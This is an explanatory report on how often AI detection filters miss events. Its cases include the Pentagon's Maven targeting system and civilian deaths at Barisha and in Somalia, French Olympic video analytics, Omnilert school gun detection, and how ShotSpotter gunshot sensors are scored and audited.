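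These figures measure different things, so they do not form a trend. If more than half of the detections were wrong, precision was below 50%. That is poor for choosing targets but might be good enough for a filter, since the hypothetical filter with 5.3% precision still found 80% of the relevant clips. An "accuracy" of 80% or 30% is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

The tank figures come closest to measuring recall, the share of tanks found. Suppose they do measure it, and that soldiers and software examined the same 100 tanks. Soldiers who searched all the imagery would find 84, and the software would flag 60. Soldiers who saw only what the software flagged would find between 44 and 60, depending on how many tanks both would miss. In snow they could find at most 30, however carefully they checked. If they searched all the imagery and also looked at the software's detections,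 they could find between 84 and 100. The software could therefore help or harm, depending on whether it adds to the soldiers' search or replaces it.

All of that rests on a guess that the test involved searching for objects. The soldiers and the software may instead have been naming objects already pointed out to them, in which case the figures are weak evidence of how well either one searches. The figures are also at least two years old, and computer vision has improved greatly since then. CSIS says that by all accounts the system has become dramatically better since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but it gives no newer error rate.

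After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American forces in Germany used Maven to look for Russian equipment. The algorithms had been trained on footage of the Middle East and Afghanistan, and they failed to recognise tanks in snow. The team could discover this failure because everyone knew the tanks were there. Engineers collected new satellite images, including pictures of the long line of tanks heading for Kyiv, and retrained the models overnight.

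Some information was also lost before any analyst could judge it. In Fresh Air's *America's first AI-fueled war is unfolding right now in Iran* (2026), Manson describes eight-second delays while the system loaded, because data crossed the Atlantic as many as four times. Data packets sometimes dropped out on the way. In later work on drone boats, spray on the lens could make an algorithm lose track of the ship it was following.

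By May 2022 the Americans were frequently sending the Ukrainians "points of interest", a term they chose so as not to say they were passing on targets. They sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. Those numbers convinced many officers of Maven's value, but they cover only what was found, so they don't measure recall. As late as 2023, however, a senior commander who used the system gave it a C-plus.

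### A person in the bushes and a vehicle at Barisha

Two of the most striking stories about Maven concern things that people missed and the software found.

The first took place in Somalia, where an algorithm marked someone hiding in bushes during a live American raid. None of the human screeners had noticed the person. Manson told Hendrix that such a detection could mean the difference between life and death for American troops. Even the person whose job was to promote Maven to the analysts, and who had thought it would never work, was impressed.

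The second took place in Syria in October 2019, when American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most surveillance was aimed at the compound. About 300 metres away, near the village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack on it, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an Intercept article that draws on Manson's book for Maven's role.

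The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. It tore off the right arm of their friend Barakat, a 35-year-old father of five, and partly disabled his left hand. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that his friends were driving him home after the three finished a day's work at an olive press, and that they had bought coffee on the way. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

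An engineer scoring the software would count both detections as successes, because there was a person in the bushes and a vehicle on the road. At Barisha, the software raised recall by detecting a vehicle that would otherwise have been missed, and two men died after the detection.

The commander needed to know who was in the vehicle and where it was going, and could not learn either from a correct label of "vehicle". Nor would a correct label show whether somebody hiding in the bushes during a raid was waiting to shoot or was simply frightened. Video of the three men leaving the olive press, if any camera had recorded it, might have been more useful to the commander, but a filter set to find vehicles would not have selected it.

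Saying that Maven caused the deaths would go too far. A human commander ordered the attack, and the public does not know what other information the commander had or how much time there was to consider it. Without Maven, human observers might have spotted the vehicle a minute later and reached the same decision.

### The case that better detection spares civilians

Many of the people who built Maven believed it would save lives, and they have examples. In one, American forces were about to attack when they noticed a farmer walking across the field and called off the strike. They had taken about 40 seconds to notice him, while the AI had spotted him very quickly. In other cases, the software located Marines in the middle of a fight fast enough for commanders to account for them before calling in a missile.

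The farmer's case is probably the best single argument for this kind of filter. Forty seconds is a long time when a weapon is ready to fire, and a detector that marks every person near a target could give a commander a reason to stop.

Other arguments depend on what might have happened. In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten civilians. Maven played no part in it. A member of the Maven team later wrote that the ten would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone cameras. Another member, who saw American forces fire on their own side by mistake in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot. Both may be right, but only if the people in charge missed something that a detector could have shown them. If they saw the object but misunderstood it, as may have happened at Barisha, more detections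 would not have helped.

A Google engineer who opposed the project complained to Manson that people always say AI will save lives but never say how. Kraus thinks this is easy to answer, because AI can spot civilians and warning signs that people overlook. He is less sure about the overall effect, since a military that finds targets more efficiently may also strike more of them. Total deaths could rise even if each strike became safer.

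### Somalia before and after Maven

The only public before-and-after figures for Maven come from Somalia. Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, has tracked alleged American strikes there since 2007. Manson reports that Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed. Bot Mutiny repeats Shabibi's published counts for the two years on either side of that date.

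| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The extra strikes account for most of the extra deaths. If the average strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The other 19 deaths reflect a rise in deaths per strike, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but there were only about 9 such strikes in the first period and a little over 30 in the second, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

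The rules for strikes also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and used more private contractors. In 2016, the Obama administration had already widened the grounds for strikes to include protecting American and African troops, according to The War Horse, a news site that covers the military. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes without help from software.

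Maven's early failure in Somalia further weakens the comparison. Operators disconnected the first version, so it can have had little influence during part of the "after" period. Nobody outside the military knows which of the 153 strikes involved a Maven detection. Shabibi acknowledges that Pentagon secrecy makes it almost impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

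The figures are evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes safer, because a large improvement should have shown up in deaths per strike unless the looser rules cancelled it out. They don't show that Maven killed civilians. When asked about the findings, Palantir said its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the statement that Bot Mutiny quotes contains no figures.

The choice of Somalia also affects how much anyone could learn from the trial. Manson told Hendrix that the team chose it partly because a failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers" and partly because somebody on the project knew a commander. In *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of the article, Shabibi (2026) quotes Maven's integration lead, Colin Carroll, who called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars. It is convenient to try a new filter where mistakes attract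 little attention, but that lack of attention also makes it harder to find out what the filter gets wrong.

Official counts of the dead were far lower than Airwars's. The Intercept (2020) obtained internal documents in which US Africa Command logged seven reports of American and allied attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019. Publicly, the command acknowledged no civilian casualties for that year and only two in more than a decade of strikes and raids: a woman and a child killed in April 2018.

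A similar comparison for later years would be harder because the command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. By 1 December 2026, it had announced at least 104 airstrikes in Somalia that year, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war in Iran in 2026, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System. The same day, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Fresh Air reported that more than 165 people were killed, most of them schoolgirls, and Lawfare later put the death toll at 175 or more.

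A preliminary military investigation found that the strike probably resulted from outdated intelligence. When Fresh Air reported this in March 2026, the Pentagon was still investigating whether Maven played any part, and nobody had confirmed a role for AI. The finding concerns old information about a place, which is a different failure from a detector missing or mislabeling an object.

The building had once belonged to a naval base. The Verge reports that by the time of the strike, it was listed online as a school and its playgrounds were visible in satellite images. Manson suggested on Fresh Air that AI could help with such errors if the military used it to compare its target lists with ordinary maps. A filter that searches for military equipment would not make that comparison, which requires looking for evidence that a target should come off the list.

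### Records the public cannot see

No miss rate for Maven appears to be public. The Pentagon may well have measured one, but journalists cannot easily find out, because the project has been exempt from their Freedom of Information Act requests since shortly after the Google protests of 2018. Its budget is also classified. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a related program combined, but that total does not show how much goes to testing.

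The military rarely discloses which strikes used AI. An early exception came in February 2024, after American aircraft hit 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify targets, which Airwars describes as the first such public statement about individual American strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty in the Iraqi strikes, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that Central Command later said it "did not know" what part AI had played in those strikes. If that answer was accurate, the command could not tell whether the software had contributed to his death.

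The Pentagon will not say whether it used Maven to find the boats it struck in the Caribbean, according to *Why won’t the Pentagon say if it’s using AI*, a newsletter article by theiceman that puts the number of people killed at 221. Outside analysts have worked out which drones, missiles and infrared sensors the military used, because hardware leaves traces in the published footage. But the footage does not show whether a person or an algorithm noticed a boat first.

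Supporters argue that Maven should make war easier to audit, because the system tags each piece of data and lets headquarters follow what happened. This could be an advantage over phone calls and paper printouts. An investigator could use the records to trace how the vehicle at Barisha went from a detection to a target, and how long the commander had to decide. The tags would help less if the software failed to mark a farmer in a field, because he would appear only in the original video.

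## Official evaluations of public cameras in France, London and Australia

Civilian authorities have published far more about their camera filters than the Pentagon has about Maven. In May 2023 the French parliament authorised an experiment using software to analyse live video at large public events, in time for the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games in Paris. It also required a committee to evaluate the results. The Comité d’évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025) gives results for each user of the software and explains why hardly anyone counted misses.

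One half of the committee consisted of legislators, academics and a senior judge. The other half represented the services that used the software, including the police, the national railway company SNCF and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. Both halves approved the findings on performance, so the report is unlikely to be unfair to those services, but findings that favour them warrant a little more caution.

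SNCF has about 70,000 cameras in its stations and trains but only a few dozen people to watch them, so it is easy to see the case for a filter.

### What the French software could look for

A decree listed eight kinds of event the software could flag: an abandoned object, a weapon, a person or vehicle going the wrong way, someone in a forbidden or sensitive zone, a person on the ground after a fall, a crowd movement, an overly dense crowd, and a fire. The law banned facial recognition and allowed only live use, so the police could not search recordings for a suspect. A person had to decide how to respond to each alert.

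The law also required the software to log every event it detected. Such a log helps inspectors trace false alarms, but it doesn't include events the software missed.

Four users took part: the Paris police, SNCF and RATP, which used software from Wintics, and the city of Cannes, which used software from Videtics. According to the Comité d'évaluation, by the end of 2024 they had used the software at 33 events, in about 70 places and on about 800 cameras. The camera figure is the sum of the most cameras each user ran at one time. RATP alone used 830 cameras during the Olympics, because every two or three days it changed which 250 to 300 of them the software analysed.

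Before the purchase, France's national testing laboratory had tried five competing products on images the interior ministry made for the purpose. The committee found that results in real places differed from laboratory results. For example, technicians had adjusted the cameras in fine weather, and heavy rain at the start of the Olympics affected detection so badly that users temporarily switched some cameras off. The software also worked much worse at night.

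### Zones, thresholds and bare alerts

Technicians first chose which events the software should detect on each camera, then drew a polygon on the picture to mark where an event would count. For crowd density, they also set a threshold, such as a number of people per square metre. Finally, they ran the software on live video without using the alerts, and adjusted the settings.

The polygon marking the track was hard to draw because, in a flat image, the head and chest of a passenger standing on the platform can appear to be over the track. A polygon covering the whole track therefore flags people who are safe. Shrinking the polygon removes those false alarms, but someone who climbs down into the part left out may not trigger an alert. If a knock or maintenance work moves the camera, the polygon covers the wrong area, and both kinds of error become more common until someone redraws it.

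An interior ministry official had to be present while technicians made these adjustments, which limited the time available. SNCF told the Senate that the work should take several days or even weeks, so that the software is exposed to different crowds, light and weather.

An alert gave the camera, the time and the type of event, but did not mark what had triggered it. The reviewer had to work that out from the picture, which the Comité d'évaluation reports was not always easy. RATP would have liked a mark on the screen, but SNCF did not want one because it preferred its staff to analyse the image without being steered. SNCF's view fits the laboratory finding that people search less of an image when software marks part of it. Without a mark, however, a reviewer who can't find the cause may dismiss a correct alert.

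SNCF's system immediately deleted the analysed video, with its outlines of people and objects, but the ordinary recordings lasted longer. RATP kept video from the experiment for 24 hours, and its normal system keeps footage for three days, or seven for about 1,500 cameras. Staff could therefore have checked the recordings for missed events, at least within a day, but they could not have seen what the software had outlined.

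SNCF's reviewers could open any of 11,000 station cameras in the Paris region, whether or not the software had flagged it. But there were so few reviewers that a camera with no alert would usually have gone unwatched.

### What the alerts turned out to be

The table gives the number of alerts and the number that the users judged correct. It combines the committee's counts with some from SNCF, which Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025) obtained for *Rapport d'information*, a review for the French Senate.

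| User and period | Event | Alerts | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNCF, six events over 56 days | Intrusion | 893 | 660 | 74% |
| | Abandoned object | 629 | 206 | 33% |
| | Crowd density | 28 | 28 | 100% |
| | Crowd movement | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| RATP, Olympics | Intrusion | 1,546 | 1,222 | 79% |
| | Abandoned object | 193 | 42 | 22% |
| | Crowd density | 346 | 305 | 88% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd density | 401 | 359 | 90% |
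| | Wrong direction | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| | Fire | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| | Crowd movement | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The Paris police kept no such figures during the Olympics themselves, on the grounds that officers had not yet got used to the software.

Abandoned objects gave the most trouble. During the Olympics, SNCF received 270 alerts for them, of which 168 were wrong, including 94 for station furniture and 35 for puddles, reflections or patches of light. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 were for cleaning and maintenance equipment. That left 21 alerts worth a reviewer's attention, or 8% of the total. The software also sometimes flagged people who were sitting still, particularly homeless people, as abandoned objects.

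Whether an alert is correct depends partly on the definition used. A suitcase may look abandoned because its owner is standing just outside the picture. A maintenance worker on the tracks is in a forbidden zone but has permission to be there. The Comité d’évaluation distinguishes technical false alarms, where the software is wrong about what is in the picture, from operational ones, where it is right but nobody needs to be alerted.

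RATP had 2,085 alerts during the Olympics. Their precision was 75% if all 1,569 technically correct alerts are counted, but 0.7% if only the 14 relevant to operations are counted. RATP attributes the gap to the many security teams already in its stations, who would have dealt with most problems on the spot.

Some of the published percentages are wrong, though the errors don't change the overall findings. The committee says that more than 80% of SNCF's 989 Olympic alerts were correct, but by its own counts the figure can be at most 78%, even if every correct intrusion alert from all six events came from the Olympics. Dumont and de La Gontrie put the precision of SNCF's abandoned-object alerts at 23%, but the committee's counts give 33%.

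SNCF's staff also left 540 of the 1,552 alerts in the table unhandled. Of the 1,012 they handled, they judged 357 relevant to their work. They judged 57% of the handled intrusion alerts relevant, compared with 10% of the handled alerts for abandoned objects.

During the Cannes film festival in May 2024, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alarms in 13 days, about two a minute around the clock, and one police officer was on duty to handle them. Officers processed 25,639 of the alarms. None of the alarms required anyone to go to the scene. Only the detectors for forbidden zones and wrong-way movement worked at all, and fewer than 40% of their alarms were well founded.

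### Settings chosen to keep alerts down

After the festival, Cannes raised the software's alert threshold to lighten the officers' work. Managers and officers both called the change decisive. It may well have been right, since nobody can give proper attention to two alarms a minute. But it also illustrates the pressure, described earlier, to cut false alarms even if misses increase. The city also chose better camera positions and had more time to prepare, so some of the improvement probably did not reduce recall.

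Other users did much the same in advance. They often set the density threshold high, for instance at more than five people per square metre in a group of more than ten. The Comité d’évaluation says this is why Cannes had no density alerts during its festival. RATP told the software to report a crowd movement only if people were moving very fast. It had one such alert before the Games, at a Taylor Swift concert, and none during them.

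The committee judged the software broadly satisfactory for detecting intrusion, movement in the wrong direction and crowd density, but warned that users had sometimes deliberately configured it to limit false alerts. A precision of 90% or 100% for density therefore doesn't measure how often a dangerous crowd formed without an alert.

The Paris police decided not to use the software's fall detector in operations because, during the preparations, it could not tell a person lying on the ground from any object of similar size. Switching it off eliminated its false alarms, but also meant that the software would miss everyone who collapsed. In Cannes, the software once flagged a pavement as a fallen person.

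The committee's description of the software suggests that it also missed many abandoned bags. It could not identify people, so it treated a bag as attended if anyone was close to it, even a stranger. It generally recognised luggage correctly when the space around it was completely empty, which is unusual in a station or outside a stadium. In a dense crowd, some people could also hide others who had entered a forbidden zone.

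Smaller settings had similar effects. Technicians could make the software wait before reporting another event in the same zone, to avoid repeated alerts about the same thing. RATP cut that wait to 30 seconds so it wouldn't miss important events on its busy network. Users could also limit the hours of analysis, for example to prevent alerts at night when nobody was there to read them.

### From alerts to interventions

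Very few alerts led to action. The Paris police attributed one intervention to the software, for an intrusion at Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing and canoeing site east of Paris. SNCF counted seven interventions, with three before the Games, three during the Olympics and one during the Paralympics. The one during the Paralympics concerned an abandoned object at the Gare du Nord, where staff set up a cordon and called a dog team. RATP's reviewers referred 62 cases to its security control room, and a few of those led to action. In Cannes, officers checked a reported weapon at the Christmas market and found a blunt katana won at the funfair.

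The Comité d’évaluation called the number of interventions extremely low for the technical and financial resources involved in the experiment, which cost about €0.9 million. But the Games were an odd time to look for a benefit, because an average of 30,000 police officers and gendarmes were on duty in the Paris region each day and noticed most incidents themselves. At one stadium, a camera watched a side entrance where police were already checking everyone who came in.

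At Vaires, by contrast, the committee found that the software had real operational value, despite false alarms from branches, animals and insects. The police pointed cameras at a large closed area across the river from the competitions, where no patrol was permanently stationed, and sent drones to check alerts. SNCF followed the same reasoning when it did not use the software in the stations next to the Stade de France, which had plenty of police. It also excluded stations where nobody could have responded to an alert in time.

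A low number of interventions is weak evidence about recall, because it could mean that the software missed many incidents, that few occurred, or that officers on the ground reached them first.

### The Senate's reading and the extension

Dumont and de La Gontrie concluded that the results were too limited to justify either making the software permanent or abandoning it. They recommended extending the experiment, allowing it outside major events and letting users choose among more products. They also argued that interventions should not be the only measure of success, since an alert can help a reviewer even if nobody needs to go to the scene.

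All four users wanted to continue. Five of SNCF's six video patrollers said so in an internal survey, and one told the committee that false alerts didn't bother him because he could always see why they had happened. A Paris officer was less enthusiastic, saying the technology was perhaps the future but not the present. These opinions are useful evidence about workload and ease of use, but not about recall.

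The senators were surprised that the users had no common method of evaluation. They wanted the law to guarantee a future committee's independence, and they wanted users to help define the measurements early on. Yet none of their five formal proposals specifically calls for a count of misses, so a longer experiment could also end without one.

Parliament then considered an extension in a bill on the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps. According to a Sénat report, a joint committee of both chambers agreed on an article that prolongs the experiment and gives the staff involved more support on ethics. A speaker in the law committee of the Assemblée nationale pointed out that the extension would end in 2028, before the Games, but still thought the period was right because an experiment should not go on forever.

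In summer 2026 France's Constitutional Council upheld almost all of a second law, a security law known as RIPOST. *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group that campaigns against algorithmic video surveillance, lists it first among the law's main measures.

### A year at Willesden Green

Transport for London, the public body that runs the Underground, tested similar software at one station, Willesden Green in north-west London, from October 2022 to September 2023. The Comité d'évaluation reproduces the French interior ministry's short account of the trial. The original aim was to catch fare evaders, but the software was also meant to detect crowd movements, crime and antisocial behaviour.

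Documents released by Transport for London reportedly show more than 44,000 alerts from one station, some 19,000 of them live. That is about 120 alerts a day, roughly 50 of them live. SNCF's software produced about 28 a day while analysing up to 300 cameras, but it was detecting different things, so the comparison is little help in judging which system was better. Alert totals mainly measure workload, and precision and recall cannot be calculated from them.

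Assaults were hard to detect. Several times, the software raised an alert when a passenger had only lifted an arm. If such a detector responds to raised arms, it will probably miss a robbery in which the attacker keeps both hands low. The false alarms therefore hint at which assaults the software missed, although they can't show how many there were.

According to the French account, the trial served mainly to improve the software. Police officers showed weapons to the cameras while the station was closed, so that the software could learn to recognise them. The developers could also have used this exercise to measure recall, by keeping some of the footage out of training and counting how many of the weapons in it the software found. Even that test would have been easier than normal use, because a weapon displayed in an empty station is much easier to see than one under a coat at rush hour.

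### Two human checks in Queensland

Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras have two stages of human review. Staff at the company that supplies the system check the images the software flags, and the state's revenue office reviews those that remain before anyone is fined. The Queensland Audit Office's figures for 2024 show roughly how much each stage removed.

| Stage | Cases assessed | Share that went further |
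|---|---|---|
| Software | 208.4 million | 1.3% |
| Supplier's reviewers | 2.7 million | 5% |
| Revenue office | 137,000 | 83% |
| Fines | 114,000 | |

Two human checks protect drivers well against false accusations. The supplier's reviewers dismissed about 19 in 20 of the cases they saw, and the revenue office rejected about a sixth of the rest. Neither check can catch any offences among the 205.7 million assessments that the software did not send to reviewers.

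The first group of reviewers also filters what the revenue office sees, and it withheld about 2.56 million cases. If only 1% of those were real offences, that stage alone would have lost about 25,600 offences, more than a fifth of the number of fines issued. Testing only the software would not reveal these losses.

The state's auditors reviewed the system in 2025, but they assessed how well the government manages the ethical risks of AI. iTnews reported that they criticised missing ethical checks. A department could add all of those checks and still not know the system's recall.

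### Who checked what the software did not flag

French evaluators made a few attempts to find events the software had missed. The Comité d'évaluation explains that a full count would have required people to watch all the video and compare it with the alerts. It repeatedly asked for a sample to be checked instead, but only some users did anything similar, and only occasionally. Users said they lacked time and staff. The committee accepted this explanation for crowd movements but found it less convincing for other events.

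SNCF compared the alerts with incident reports sent to its control room. It found no reported incident of the right type on the cameras and at the times covered by the experiment, so the comparison could not show whether the software worked. The reports would also leave out any trespasser whom staff had not noticed.

Whether software is judged to have missed an event can depend on whether the evaluation covers only what its cameras could see. On 30 July 2024 there were difficulties at the Gare de Lyon, a large Paris station, and SNCF examined whether the software should have reported an overcrowded area. It concluded that none of the cameras set up for crowd density could have seen one, so by that reasoning the software made no error. A controller who relied on the system to warn of crowding anywhere in the station would still have considered the lack of an alert a miss.

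The clearest check for missed detections took place at Vaires. When committee members visited during the Paralympics, they learned that the software had detected two police patrols entering the closed area. Nobody had checked whether other patrols had entered without triggering an alert, although the police could easily have found out. The police then checked at the committee's request and found that no other patrols had entered that day.

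The software detected both police patrols. This is a good result, and the method was sound because the patrols were known from a source other than the software, but the sample is tiny. A filter that catches only 22% of intruders would still catch two out of two about once in 20 tries. Police patrols also have no reason to hide, unlike someone trying to slip into an Olympic site.

Cannes had a similar opportunity with weapons, since it knew that police and soldiers in the streets were armed. At the film festival, the software missed some of the officers' guns, especially those held close to the body. At the Christmas market, where the city used lower cameras and better settings, the software detected the weapons of soldiers on patrol, but it also flagged toy guns. The committee does not report how many real weapons passed the cameras, so recall cannot be calculated.

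Dumont and de La Gontrie report that SNCF designed an indicator to measure recall but never calculated it, because that would have required either staging events or comparing its alerts with real incidents that should have caused them. SNCF said that the conditions and the tight schedule ruled this out. As far as the senators could learn, no other user ran such a test.

Staged events would probably have been the easiest way to measure what the software missed. During the 20 days of the Olympics, RATP's 300 streams produced 1,222 correct intrusion alerts, or about one per stream every five days, so finding missed intrusions in randomly chosen video would have meant watching a great deal of it. Staff could instead have walked into forbidden zones, left suitcases on platforms or lain down on the floor, and counted the alerts. The committee had wanted this done. During a site visit, its members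 saw that a single step in the wrong direction could trigger an alert, which suggests that a larger test would have needed little equipment.

Queensland could do something similar by having officers drive past the cameras with phones in their hands. Its programme also has weekly accuracy audits, but these can reveal what both the software and the supplier's reviewers missed only if they include photographs that the software cleared and cases that the reviewers dismissed. Both would have to be saved before any deletion.

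## Missed events that other records brought to light

When SNCF compared its alerts with incident reports, it found no incident it could use to test the software. Outside records have been more informative in American schools, cities and forests, where gunshot victims, emergency callers and fire crews have revealed events that a filter did not flag. In a few places, people have counted these missed events.

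### A gun in a school cafeteria

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed one classmate, wounded another and then shot himself. The school district had Omnilert software, which analyses video from existing security cameras and sends an alert when it detects a visible gun. Gizmodo reports that the district signed a two-year, $1 million contract for it in 2023. The software sent no alert about the student's pistol, so reviewers had nothing to check. The miss became known because people in the cafeteria saw the shooting.

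The district and Omnilert gave different reasons why the software missed the gun. A district spokesperson said the shooter was too far from the cameras, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). Omnilert's chief executive said the gun was not visible, as Musa reported for CNN. After the wounded student sued Omnilert, the company gave WPLN News a fuller account. It said school officials had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, including only one in the cafeteria, which was pointing at a different part of the room. The lawsuit gives Omnilert an interest in that explanation, but the cafeteria camera's recording should show where it was pointing.

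The same cafeteria camera flagged the guns of police officers who arrived afterwards, which Omnilert cites as proof that the system was fully functional. Those detections are good evidence that the software was running and could recognise a gun held in plain view, but much weaker evidence of how often it would catch a pistol kept hidden until the moment of firing.

If Omnilert's account is right, the detector made no error, because no camera running the software could have seen the event. SNCF gave the same reason in the Gare de Lyon case. The district has since added Omnilert to more cameras and installed a second detection system, from Evolv, in all its middle and high schools. Extra cameras would help whether the shooter was too far away or outside the frame.

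A shooting in a crowded cafeteria always comes to light, but a gun that a student carries past a camera and takes home usually doesn't. Suppose students carry 100 visible guns past a district's cameras, and the software flags 40 of those guns. If one of the other 60 is later fired and nobody finds out about the rest, the district's records will contain 40 detections and one miss. Recall calculated from those records would be 98%, but the actual recall is 40%. A district whose software really had missed only one of 41 guns would have the same records.

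What the public learns also depends on who survives and whether anyone listens. The public knows the passengers' side of the Barisha strike because a survivor spoke to a reporter.

### An alert that reviewers had cancelled

In October 2025, Omnilert's software flagged Taki Allen, a student, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that he had been eating Doritos with friends after football practice and had put the empty bag in his pocket. Minutes later, police pointed guns at him, ordered him to the ground, handcuffed him, and searched him, finding the bag.

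The district had a human check meant to prevent this. Its software analyses video from more than 7,000 cameras and sends each alert to trained safety staff, who validate or cancel it. They call the police only after validating an alert, according to the district's account in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student's Bag of Chips for Gun*. The school's principal said in a statement reported by CNN that the staff reviewed this alert, saw that there was no weapon and cancelled it. The police still received a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes police video of the officers questioning the alert afterwards.

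The reviewers were right, but their decision did not stop the police response. An auditor who looked only at the reviewers' decisions would count this alert as a correctly rejected false alarm. The failure became known because the person it harmed could describe it. A similar failure could follow a correct alert if a reviewer confirmed a gun but the message never reached an officer. An auditor would have to compare the reviewers' decisions with what the police did next to find either kind of failure.

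The company and the district both said the technology had worked. The Baltimore Banner reported that the district announced more staff training and that a county councilman who had called for a review of the procedures later praised how the schools and police responded. Training could make a cancellation more likely to take effect, but it would not change what the software flags.

### How gunshot sensors are scored

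Gunshot sensors record sound rather than pictures, but their alerts go through the same two stages. ShotSpotter, the best-known system, uses microphones on rooftops and poles. Software classifies loud noises, then employees of its maker, now called SoundThinking, listen to the recordings and decide within about a minute whether to alert the police. The police receive no alert for sounds that the software or the employees dismiss. Shootings leave more outside records than most events a camera might miss, because residents call 911, officers find shell casings and wounded people go to the hospital.

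New York's contract requires the company to detect at least 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covers, excluding silenced and small-calibre guns. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in 2024, gives the formula:

score = alerts ÷ (alerts + missed incidents + false negatives)

In this contract, a "missed incident" is a confirmed shooting that the system did not detect, and a "false negative" is one that it detected but the software or a reviewer dismissed. Both are misses in the usual sense, because the police got no alert.

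The formula resembles recall, but it counts every alert as a success, even if the noise was a firework. In June 2023 the police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings, classed 47 as unfounded and could not confirm or rule out the other 771. A missed shooting lowers the score only if the police confirm it and tell the company.

The company can therefore raise its score by sending more false alarms. In Manhattan in February 2022, it sent 105 alerts and missed 30 confirmed shootings, for a score of 78%. Another 165 alerts about fireworks would have raised the score to 90% without detecting any more gunshots. The contract gives a supplier a reason to lower its alert threshold, whereas Cannes raised its threshold because of false alarms.

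In 2022, the company sent 1,518 alerts in Manhattan and missed 213 confirmed shootings, for a score of 88%. A fairer calculation would count only the alerts that police confirmed as shootings. In the months the auditors sampled, police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts across the city. If the same was true of Manhattan in 2022, between about 121 and 304 of its alerts were confirmed shootings, and recall, the share of confirmed shootings that produced an alert, was between 36% and 59%. This is a rough estimate, because Manhattan may differ from the rest of the city. An alert can also lead officers to shell casings they would not otherwise have found, which would make recall look too high.

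The police objected that investigators sometimes confirm a shooting after the first report. The police don't record how often this happens, so the auditors could not test the claim. SoundThinking (2024) replied in a 47-page letter that the audit gave too little weight to how quickly alerts bring officers to a scene, and that ShotSpotter beats the 90% standard in the overwhelming majority of months. The second claim is true under the contract's formula except in Manhattan, where the system fell short in 30 of 41 months up to December 2022. The company blamed noise and dense buildings for the misses and moved some sensors. In the first half of 2023, every borough scored above 90%.

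In a later statement, SoundThinking pointed out that its New York contracts include performance standards and penalties. The auditors confirmed that the city deducted money for two quarters of 2022, but those penalties depend on the same formula.

### Shootings without an alert

Type Investigations (2024), working with the newspaper South Side Weekly, compared Chicago police records of gun crimes from January 2023 to August 2024 with alerts from the gunshot-detection system ShotSpotter. The reporters left out shootings inside buildings and vehicles, which the system is not designed to detect. They counted a shooting as detected if there was an alert within half a mile and one hour of it. By this test, the system missed 22% of the gun crimes, including at least 180 killings. The true share was probably higher, because with more than 70,000 alerts in that time, some shootings must have matched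 an alert for something else.

Detection was best in February 2023, at nearly 86%, and worst that July, at about 70%. The company did not explain the difference. Fireworks may be part of the reason, because a reviewer who hears hundreds of them in a week might dismiss a real shot.

The reporters also obtained a Chicago police list that shows a higher miss rate, with no alert for 41% of the shootings that killed or wounded someone in the coverage area. The list may include indoor shootings, which would make the system look worse than it was.

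The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* covers a year-long trial in Durham, North Carolina, that ended in December 2023. Gunfire killed or wounded someone in 52 incidents in the trial area. Callers to 911 reported 50 of these, and the sensors produced an alert for 26, a recall of 50%. Human or system error explained eight of the 26 incidents without an alert. If the other 18 were all of a kind the system is not meant to detect, such as indoor shootings, excluding them raises recall to 76% (26 of 34). The 50% figure is more useful for deciding whether Durham could do without 911 calls.

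| Outside record | Share with no alert |
|---|---|
| Chicago, police list of shootings with someone killed or wounded | 41% |
| Chicago, the same kind of shooting outdoors, matched by reporters | 30% |
| Chicago, those outdoor shootings plus reckless gunfire | 22% |
| Durham, incidents with someone killed or wounded | 50% |
| Durham, all 282 confirmed gunshot incidents | 40% |

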